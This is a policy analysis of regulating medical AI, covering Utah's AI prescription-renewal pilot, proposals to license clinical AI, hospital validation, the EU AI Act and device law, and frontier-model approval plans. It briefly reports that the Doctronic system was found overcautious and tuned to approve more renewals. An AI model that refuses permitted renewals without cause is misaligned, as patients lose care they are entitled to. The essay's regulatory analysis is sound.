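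Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting prescriptions. Faster renewals could help with that, but not with medication missed because of side effects or complicated regimens. After seven months, the pilot was still in stage one, in which a doctor checks every renewal, so its results are weak evidence about what would happen without that check.

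### Doctors object

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed within six months.

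The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop stage one, but it doesn't help justify stage three, when human review becomes occasional. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to that change. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

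Patients may forget or misunderstand their medical history. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. The state's slides list improved record requirements among its changes to the pilot.

Liability is also unsettled. Ordinarily, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company behind an AI bears the same responsibility. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. Utah has waived professional discipline for the named prescriber but not lawsuits, so a doctor could in principle be sued over a renewal they never saw.

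### Federal law still applies

Utah waived only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a paper on the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, raised two questions about federal law in an interview with the University of Illinois News Bureau.

First, the software may be a medical device, although Doctronic's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The federal exemption for decision support covers only advice that a health professional can independently review. A physician reviews the result in stage one, but in stage three nobody would review most renewals before the patient got the drug, so the exemption would be very hard to claim. The physician Eric Bressman also thinks the software meets the FDA's definition of a device. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he notes that the agency has not commented publicly on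 the pilot.

The FDA did tell The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that it had not authorized any AI chatbots, presumably not counting UpDoc.

The second question is whether software can authorize a refill at all. Federal drug law requires a "practitioner licensed by law", and Gerke reads this as a licensed human. Utah would have trouble arguing that its AI qualifies, because the state has only promised not to enforce a licensing rule and has not given the AI a license. Utah could point to the doctor named on each renewal, but in stage three that doctor might not have made any decision. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe if both the state and the FDA had authorized it, but the bill had not left committee by April 2026.

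Utah added three more pilots in October 2026, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because no doctor has already decided that the drug suits the patient. About 40 more proposals were awaiting evaluation when the state prepared its slides.

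### Proposals to license AI

Bressman is open to AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards like those for doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) argues that device rules suit narrow tools, whereas a generative model can do many kinds of clinical work. It proposes replacing a single clearance with something closer to a medical career, in which the AI passes assessments, works within limits and remains under supervision. Under the FDA's discussion paper, by contrast, the agency would still authorize each product.

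Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a detailed plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. It concerns AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it would work at a rural clinic that had lost most of its doctors:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
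2. It then works at the clinic under supervision, as a new doctor does in residency. Clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a license for certain tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The license expires after one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

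A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services would run the system, paid for by fees from developers. Congress would have to create the office, and its certification would bind the states.

Other proposals would also have AI earn its autonomy. Blumenthal and Patel (2024), two former federal health technology officials, argue in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* for overseeing generative AI more like a clinician than a device, with training, tests and supervised practice. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, see this approach as a long-term option, with an AI agent gaining independence in steps as it demonstrates safe performance in structured training.

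Some groups would rather leave licensing to the states. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors medical AI, published a model bill called the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), and several state bills follow the institute's template. Slides from the state of Utah also suggest a licensing system in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

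| Proposal | Who would issue the license | What the AI must show | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new federal office | Exam results, then supervised work at the site | Named tasks in one setting | One or two years |
| Bressman and colleagues | A central authority, perhaps within the FDA | Competencies chosen for the risks of AI | Supervised or independent practice | Continuing surveillance |
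| Cicero Institute | The state | Validated competency | Broad authority to practice, based on that competency | Two-year provisional license at first |
| State of Utah | The state, with a role for the FDA | Evaluated training and a digital residency | Not settled | Continuing state enforcement |

The proposals also differ on liability. According to Penn LDI, Bressman and colleagues' framework would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable at first, then shift liability to developers as the AI became more independent. The Cicero bill would instead protect companies from some liability during the trial period if they substantially followed the rules. That would encourage companies to take part, but the protection would apply when the least was known about their products.

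A similar model bill, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, declares autonomous clinical AI a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". Classifying software this way in state law does not remove it from the federal definition of a device. Bergman points out that the power to settle conflicts between state and federal rules belongs to Congress.

### What an exam can predict

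A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works fairly well because people who have one of the abilities a doctor needs tend to have the others, and because teachers have already watched the candidate work for years. Someone who can explain how to treat a blood clot, for example, can usually also tell when a patient has misunderstood a question.

Neither assumption is safe for a language model. Medscape's *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2025) describes how a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. In the randomized trial described earlier, models also did far better alone than when ordinary people used them. Bressman supports licensing but thinks a board-style exam is no longer "a meaningful benchmark".

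The supervised period in Bergman's plan partly meets this objection, and would probably reveal more than the exam. Examiners can also test a model much more thoroughly than they can test a person. They could give it 100,000 cases in a weekend and repeat each one in ten different wordings, and the results would apply to every copy of that version.

A more serious problem is that the model changes between exams. A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor's skills change gradually. If the developer released a new version every four months, a two-year license would span six versions. If the license covered only the version tested, the clinic would have to repeat the supervised period for each new one. If each period covered 250 patients, as in Utah's first stage, the clinic's clinicians would review 750 patients a year. If the license also covered later versions, most patients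 would see a version that had never passed the exam.

Doctronic's pilot shows how easily this could happen. After reviewers found the system overcautious, the company's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be a sensible improvement, but the system would then approve renewals for some patients whom the earlier version would have sent to a doctor, and the favorable results so far do not cover those patients.

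A license also gives a doctor a personal reason to be careful, since losing it can end a career. Because a model has no career, any penalty has to fall on the developer or the clinic, so a model's license would work only if one of them had a good deal at stake.

### Why hospitals test AI on their own patients

A tool's performance can vary between hospitals, so some hospitals check it on their own patients before relying on it. This *local validation* usually uses past records or a shadow deployment.

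The best-known cautionary example is a model that Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold to hospitals to predict *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a conventional statistical model, not a language model. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis.

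| | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | 33% |
| Patients without sepsis whom it correctly left alone | 83% |
| Alerts that were correct | 12% |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

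A model's performance can vary this much because hospitals treat different patients, order tests at different times and record the same event differently. They may also disagree on when sepsis begins. A model can also learn from signs that doctors have already acted, such as an order for antibiotics. It then looks accurate when tested on old records but gives doctors little new information.

How common a disease is matters too, even if the model detects it equally well everywhere. The share of alerts that are correct is

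sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With Michigan's figures, 12% of alerts are correct. At a hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that less than 4% are correct, or about one in 26, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions but revised the model in 2022, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Local training improved the model's fit with each hospital's patients, but it also meant that hospitals would be running different versions, so one hospital's results would be an even weaker guide to how well the model would work at another.

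Bergman concludes that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a particular hospital's patients. Bergman also wants hospitals to give staff a way to report harm and to set up a group that decides which AI tools to buy, monitor and retire.

### What hospitals check

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance recommending that hospitals assign responsibility for AI, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital could ignore it without losing accreditation. European law, by contrast, puts some duties directly on those who deploy AI.

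Many hospitals already do some testing. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. In the federal health IT office's survey for 2024, the shares evaluating accuracy and bias were higher, at 82% and 74%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital can truthfully say yes after testing only some of its models. The surveys also mainly cover models that predict one outcome, such as a return to the hospital, which are easier to check than a chatbot's advice.

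### Who has no one to check

A deployer can find problems that neither the FDA nor a licensing exam would, such as nurses ignoring an alert or doctors approving drafts without reading them. Bergman similarly argues that federal review of powerful models examines the model, whereas "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer."

Small hospitals will find this hardest. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 30 of them develop sepsis. If a tool catches 20 of the 30, its sensitivity is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 81%, which is too wide to tell a mediocre tool from a good one. Collecting 400 cases, the number required for the retinal software described earlier, would take more than 13 years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. The hospital may also have no staff who know how to run the test.

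Rural hospitals could pool their cases or pay a larger hospital to do the testing, which would give them more precise results, but about patients somewhat less like their own. That is probably worthwhile for a hospital with 30 cases a year, but not for a large one with thousands. Local checks therefore work best as an addition to outside testing. If they replaced it, the clinics with the fewest doctors, which have the most to gain from AI, would have the weakest protection.

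Someone using a chatbot at home has no deployer. Utah's rules for the Doctronic pilot cover only prescription renewals. The company's free chatbot, which Doctronic told the state served tens of thousands of people a day, is outside the agreement. If a patient asks the renewal service for more blood pressure pills, a physician reviews the request, at least in stage one, but the agreement does not require anyone to check the free chatbot's answer when the same patient asks whether to stop taking them.

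## The European Union: duties for model, product and deployer

American hospitals that test AI on their own patients mostly do so by choice. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes part of this oversight compulsory. It also gives duties to model developers, whom American device law does not regulate. A medical product built on a general-purpose model must satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021 and covers devices with or without AI.

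The guidance document MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025) explains how the two laws fit together. The MDCG, a group of national device regulators, endorsed it jointly with the EU's board of AI authorities. The guidance is not binding, and some of its dates are now wrong because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026.

### Device classes and private certifiers

As in the United States, a product's purpose decides whether it is a medical device. European regulators take that purpose from the sponsor's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Unlike the American regulation, their definition does not mention design. It would therefore probably be harder in Europe to argue that ChatGPT is a device on the grounds that OpenAI built nothing to stop people asking it about symptoms.

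The regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in Class IIa and moves up with the harm such a decision could cause:

| Possible result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

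Taken literally, this rule would put most diagnostic software in Class III, because a wrong diagnosis of almost any serious disease can kill. Official guidance therefore also considers how directly the software drives the decision. Most software with other purposes is in Class I, but few medical apps qualify. The newest example in the guidance is an app that turns selected symbols into speech. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, dismissed the example as irrelevant to most real products.

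Europe has no central agency like the FDA to review devices. Sponsors of Class I software usually declare compliance themselves. For higher classes, they hire a *notified body*, a private certifier that a national government has authorized to assess devices. There are 51, according to Synaptic Digest's *EU MDR reform eyes €3.3B savings, AI scope cuts*. The notified body audits how the sponsor designs and tests its products, reviews its technical documents and issues a certificate. The sponsor can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

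Notified bodies can issue a certificate without reading every file. For Class IIb, they must examine at least one representative device from each group of similar products, and MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies to AI. A company with several similar products built on one model might therefore get its certificate after the notified body closely reviews only one of those products.

### Who must do what, and when

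The AI Act has its own category of *high-risk* systems. AI software that is itself a medical device belongs to it if the device regulation requires a notified body, so nearly all software for diagnosis or treatment counts. The label does not change the product's device class, but it brings in another set of duties:

| Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Meet the Medical Device Regulation | May 2021 |
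| Model developer | Describe the model to companies that build on it (Article 53) | August 2025 |
| Developer of a very powerful model | Test for large-scale risks and reduce them (Article 55) | August 2025 |
| Sponsor | Meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements | August 2028 |
| Model developer and sponsor | Agree in writing on information and access (Article 25) | August 2028 |
| Deployer | Supervise and monitor the product (Article 26) | August 2028 |

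The last three were due to start in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay does not help model developers, because their duties already apply (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*).

### The model developer

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give regulators that documentation on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum these companies must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Evaluation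 results are part of the documentation for regulators but are not on the minimum list for companies. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model is among the most powerful.

Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, reduce large-scale risks, and protect the models from theft. Because the article is aimed at risks such as help with biological weapons, a developer could meet every duty in it with a model that confuses two kinds of insulin.

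Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This could help when a flaw in one model harms patients through several products. Each sponsor would report its own cases to national device authorities, and those authorities might all miss the pattern. The AI Office could notice it, but only if the developer learned of the cases and reported them.

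Neither article requires anyone to approve a model before its release, for medicine or any other purpose.

### The sponsor, and companies that become one

From August 2028, the sponsor of a high-risk device must manage the AI's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep logs, write clear instructions and design the product so that people can oversee it. It must also show that the product is accurate, robust and secure. The device regulation already requires much of this in general terms, but according to MDCG it does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The sponsor can cover both laws in one set of technical documents, and the notified body checks compliance with both together.

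MDCG says that training data must represent the intended patients, which nobody can show for a model trained on much of the internet. Under the AI Act, however, if a company develops a system without training a model, the data rules cover only its test data. A sponsor that adds instructions and filters to another company's finished model could claim this exception. A notified body might disagree, since the product still depends on a trained model.

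A company can take on all these duties without building much. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider, the AI Act's word for a sponsor, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A startup that adds a page of instructions to a general chatbot and sells the result for diagnosing skin cancer would become the provider of a high-risk device.

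The chatbot's developer would then no longer be responsible for that version, but it would have to help the startup. Under the European Union's amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the developer does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

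A separate rule covers companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk product, and it has no such exception. The supplier and the sponsor must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the sponsor needs to comply fully. The amendments also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

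### The hospital

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the product's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also watch how the product performs. If it seems dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the sponsor and the authorities.

A hospital does not have to test the product on its own patients before using it, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. But if its staff noticed that the product was missing dangerous cases, the hospital would have a legal duty to report it.

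Hospitals that build their own tools face fewer requirements. The device regulation lets a health institution make devices for its own use without a notified body, and MDCG concludes that such AI is not high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital could therefore turn a general model into a diagnostic aid for its own wards without involving a notified body or taking on the Act's high-risk duties. It would have to justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, which will become harder as companies certify more products. MDCG recognizes that in-house AI can be risky and promises more guidance.

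The AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, European law does not require anyone to check the answer either.

### Changing a certified product

Each law has its own test for updates. Under the device regulation, the sponsor needs its notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act requires a new assessment for a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the sponsor did not plan for at the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the product's purpose. A change has to pass both tests, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026).

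Europe also has a version of the change control plan. The sponsor can specify future changes in its technical documents, and the notified body assesses them along with the device. When the sponsor later makes those changes, MDCG does not treat them as a substantial modification or a change to the certified device, so one assessment satisfies both laws.

It is less clear whether such a plan can cover replacing a rented model. The provision on planned changes refers to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, whereas a rented model usually stays fixed until its developer releases another. The AI Act's general definition of a substantial modification helps sponsors more because it excludes any change planned at the first assessment. MDCG expects European guidance on these plans to build on work by an international regulators' forum.

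Without a plan, the time a notified body takes could determine whether the sponsor can use a new model. Suppose the sponsor needs four months to test the model and the notified body then needs a year to approve it. If the developer supplies each version for 12 months, it will withdraw the version four months before approval. If the developer supplies it for 24 months, the sponsor can use it for eight months after approval.

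The AI Act's transition rules also favor products that do not change. A device already on the market in August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. MDCG read the exemption as covering only units already sold, but the European Union's amendments extend it to new units of the same type. A sponsor could therefore avoid years of work by keeping an old model, perhaps a worse one. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include products made for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

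### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed, a German product for doctors, is based on a large language model and holds a certificate under the device regulation. *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* (Harvey, 2025) describes it as the first such product cleared by any regulatory system. The product's makers called it the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support in a statement published by VDE, a German technology association. That claim is too broad, since certified AI had already been helping radiologists for years.

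The product provides validated medical information to support diagnosis and therapy, according to the AI Quality & Testing Hub, which worked on it. It uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the language model relevant passages to answer from. heise's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* reports that the product is in Class IIb, which fits the rule above. Bad advice about treatment could seriously harm a patient, but a doctor decides whether to follow it.

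In the United States, Prof. Valmed might be exempt from device law as decision support if it shows doctors the passages each answer is based on. European law has no such exemption, so the sponsor had to get a notified body's approval.

The evidence that convinced the notified body is harder to find. Sponsors must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. Aidoc's American summary gives the sensitivity of its software for each of 11 findings, but the sponsor of a Class IIb product in Europe can share its results with the notified body alone. Prof. Valmed's partners told heise about an "AI quality stack" used in development, which describes their process but doesn't show how often the answers are right. A hospital considering the product should therefore ask for the clinical evaluation.

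The certificate does mean that an outside organization has examined the product, which is true of few medical chatbots. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes the company's own clinical documentation software as only the second product based on a language model certified in Class II. In the United States, the FDA usually treats help with documentation as administrative.

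Prof. Valmed's sponsor has both a document collection and a language model to update. The documents must change whenever doctors revise a guideline, and a plan could specify in advance which publishers qualify and who checks each addition. Replacing the language model is a bigger change, because a new model might leave out a warning or apply advice for adults to a child even when the search has found the right passage. The sponsor would therefore need the notified body's approval to replace the model, unless an approved plan already covered the change.

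Retrieval does make that change easier to test. The sponsor can give the old and new models the same questions with the same passages, and clinicians can compare each answer with the text it came from. They would find it much harder to judge a model that answered from memory. The test would still miss cases in which no guideline fits the patient and the model should report that none does.

Other health software can also use Prof. Valmed through a connection advertised on SAP's sales page, *Empower healthcare professionals with trusted AI-supported clinical decision-making*. A hospital records company that links to Prof. Valmed and keeps the product's name and purpose can probably rely on the existing certificate. If the company sold it under its own brand or offered it to patients, Article 25 would make the company a provider, and it would need its own certificate. The supply chain would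 then have four links: model developer, Prof. Valmed, records company and hospital.

### Does the developer's information help?

European law gives a sponsor more rights against its model developer than American law does. Those rights match what a sponsor needs for certification only in part:

| What the sponsor needs | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| A description of the model and the origin of its training data | The developer must supply it now |
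| The developer's evaluation results | Regulators can demand them, but the sponsor may have to negotiate |
| Known ways the model fails | Partly covered now by the duty to explain limitations, with details left to the written agreement |
| Accuracy on the sponsor's own medical task | Nothing, so the sponsor must test it |
| Notice of updates, and continued access to the old version | No explicit right, so the sponsor must negotiate |

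The written agreement could fill most of these gaps, because it must enable the sponsor to comply fully. But a startup with one medical product has little bargaining power over a developer with a billion users. If the developer offers a standard contract that promises very little, the startup's main leverage is the threat of complaining to a regulator about the supplier it depends on. This duty does not start until August 2028, so nobody yet knows how authorities will judge such a contract.

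Confidential information about a model can also fail to reach the notified body that certifies the device. The AI Office can demand a developer's evaluation results but has no role in certification, while the notified body sees mainly what the sponsor has managed to obtain. The FDA's proposed master files would avoid this problem because they would go directly to the device's reviewers.

The information is therefore most useful for certification as background. For example, a sponsor may be able to use the origin of the training data to decide which patient groups to test most carefully, but cannot use it to show that the finished product is safe for them.

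### Closing gaps or duplicating work?

The best argument for having two laws is that each covers something the other does not. The device regulation puts nearly all the responsibility on the sponsor, and only the AI Act requires anything of the model's developer. The AI Act also requires hospitals to watch for problems that a certifier cannot find by reviewing the documentation.

Critics reply that Europe already takes too long to certify devices. An official evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices simplifying the rules EU legislation in progress*). The EU has extended the transition to the device regulation several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, calls certification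 too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and for devices that hospitals make themselves. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with both laws would add complexity and delay products further.

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so they cannot have caused the delays so far. They may also duplicate less work than they appear to, since manufacturers can use one set of documents and one notified body for both the AI Act and medical device law. Under the European Union's amendments, the Commission must identify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements it can limit because product law already gives equal protection.

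Certification capacity is a more serious worry. Notified bodies that certify devices must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. They will apply by type of technology, with a separate category for generative AI. Until then, those that already meet certain conditions may assess high-risk AI. According to the amendments' preamble, this power lasts 18 months, so it would run out about six months before the high-risk duties begin. If governments are slow to process the applications, sponsors of language model products may have few certifiers to choose from when they all need one.

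In December 2025 the Commission published a plan to simplify the device regulation, which it hopes will save €3.3 billion a year. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the plan would set time limits for certification. It would also take medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would instead have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing further rules for devices.

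Lawmakers rejected that approach for devices when they negotiated the Digital Omnibus in May 2026. Parliament wanted to move every product law on the list out of the AI Act's main requirements, but the final text moved only the machinery law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The question is still open because the reform of the device regulation is a separate bill. In September, Germany's TÜV association warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the bill could still take devices out of the AI Act. Its members include certifiers, which earn fees from these assessments, but its reading of the bill is sound. Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), and member governments must agree to the final text.

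If devices did leave, developers would still have to describe their models to the companies that build on them, because Article 53 applies to the model regardless of the product. But sponsors would lose the right to a written agreement, and hospitals would no longer have a duty to monitor, unless the Commission wrote both into device law. A sponsor like Prof. Valmed's would have fewer rules to follow but less power to find out what is in the model it is responsible for.

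## Proposals to approve the model itself

European law requires developers to describe their models, but it does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. Several proposals, most of them American, would require that approval. A developer would submit each new model to a reviewer, who would test it separately from any product, and the government could keep the model off the market if it failed. Policy researchers call this *approval regulation*, and their usual example is the FDA.

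### Who would need approval

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, proposed FDA-style oversight for foundation models. According to the report, the FDA approves a company's test protocol as well as judging the results. A model developer under the same rule could not switch to an easier test after seeing how its model performed.

*Certified Safe* (2024) also favors approval for *frontier models*, the most capable general models, but not right away. Seven of its ten recommendations are for groundwork to be in place or well under way before a regulator reviews its first model.

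State lawmakers have so far chosen milder rules. California and New York passed transparency laws for large models, and Illinois followed in early 2026. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

In June 2026, two leading developers published plans for federal oversight of AI. OpenAI's would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the center's capacity to keep up would limit the strength of the requirement.

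Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would give the government more power. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Outside testers would check models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these risks.

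Amodei went further on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
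4. A much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before helping to build its successors.
5. An agency would block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a license to train. Under them, an agency could stop a model before it existed because of what it would likely be able to do. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they did not say who would enforce them.

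The plans differ mainly in whom they bind and how far the government's power reaches:

| Plan | Whom it binds | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Developers of foundation models | Approval before sale |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Frontier developers, currently about five | Mandatory evaluation, but no power to block |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above thresholds for computing and size | Power to block or reverse a release |
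| Amodei, November 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Power to block training and internal use too |

*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, gives the thresholds in Anthropic's plan. The plan would cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and that also pass a test of size, such as earning more than $500 million from AI. Neither the maker of the insulin adviser, which rents its model, nor a hospital would need approval.

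### Reactions to the November plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that a big laboratory can spread the fixed costs of compliance over one family of models, whereas many businesses run small custom ones. High thresholds would address much of this objection by exempting small developers. They would also exempt a small model that someone had altered to be dangerous, which safety advocates consider a serious risk.

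Other critics find the plan too weak. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) calls even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so a law modeled on them would not reassure him. But he agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter rules and that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors, which is also a reason to require the wait by law.

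Congress had passed nothing by early December. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have promised AI legislation, but a Columbia professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto it.

### Risks of the model and risks of a use

These proposals mostly address disasters that a model could cause or assist through any product. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus poses much the same risk in an app for writing cover letters as in a general chatbot. Reviewers can test for such abilities without knowing which products will contain the model. Biologists can ask it for the hardest steps in making a virus, and security experts can have it attack a practice network.

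Whether a patient gets a wrong insulin dose depends on the model, but also on the sponsor's instructions, the limits in the surrounding code, what the patient mentions and whether a clinician reads the answer. Reviewers who test only the model cannot see most of these factors.

Some defects are in between. Suppose a model sometimes confuses long-acting insulin with rapid-acting insulin, and does so in one of every 1,000 conversations about insulin. Reviewers could find this in the model itself. They still could not say how dangerous it was:

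- In a scribe, the doctor reads the draft note. If doctors catch nine errors out of ten, one note in 10,000 is wrong.
- A product like UpDoc takes the type of insulin from the clinician's plan, so the confusion could hardly change which drug the dose is for.
- A patient who asks a general chatbot may have nobody to catch the mistake, so the full one in 1,000 gets through.

| Risk | Can reviewers detect it in the model alone? |
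|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack | Largely, if they try hard enough to get it |
| Confusing two kinds of insulin | They can measure the error but not the harm |
| Recommending too high a dose in a particular product | Only by copying the product's instructions, limits and patients |
| Patients leaving out a symptom, or doctors signing drafts unread | No |

The division isn't perfect. A sponsor that connects a model to laboratory equipment or the internet might make it more dangerous than it was when reviewers tested it. Testers may also find no weapons risk only because they didn't ask the right question. Still, the division explains why a model could pass every test in Amodei's plan and be a terrible insulin adviser. Under the June version, a regulator would not have the power to block a model for giving bad insulin advice.

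For what he calls downstream applications, including medicine, Amodei worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will overlook risks. His example is new drugs rather than medical software. But his essays give the FDA no reason to expect model approval to take over any of its work on devices.

### What one review could do for many products

A model review designed for medicine could look for the errors in the middle of that table. If 50 products used the same model, one team could measure how often it confuses drugs, misses signs of an emergency or gives in to a patient who wants a different answer. Otherwise each sponsor would have to look for the same errors, with less money and less access to the model.

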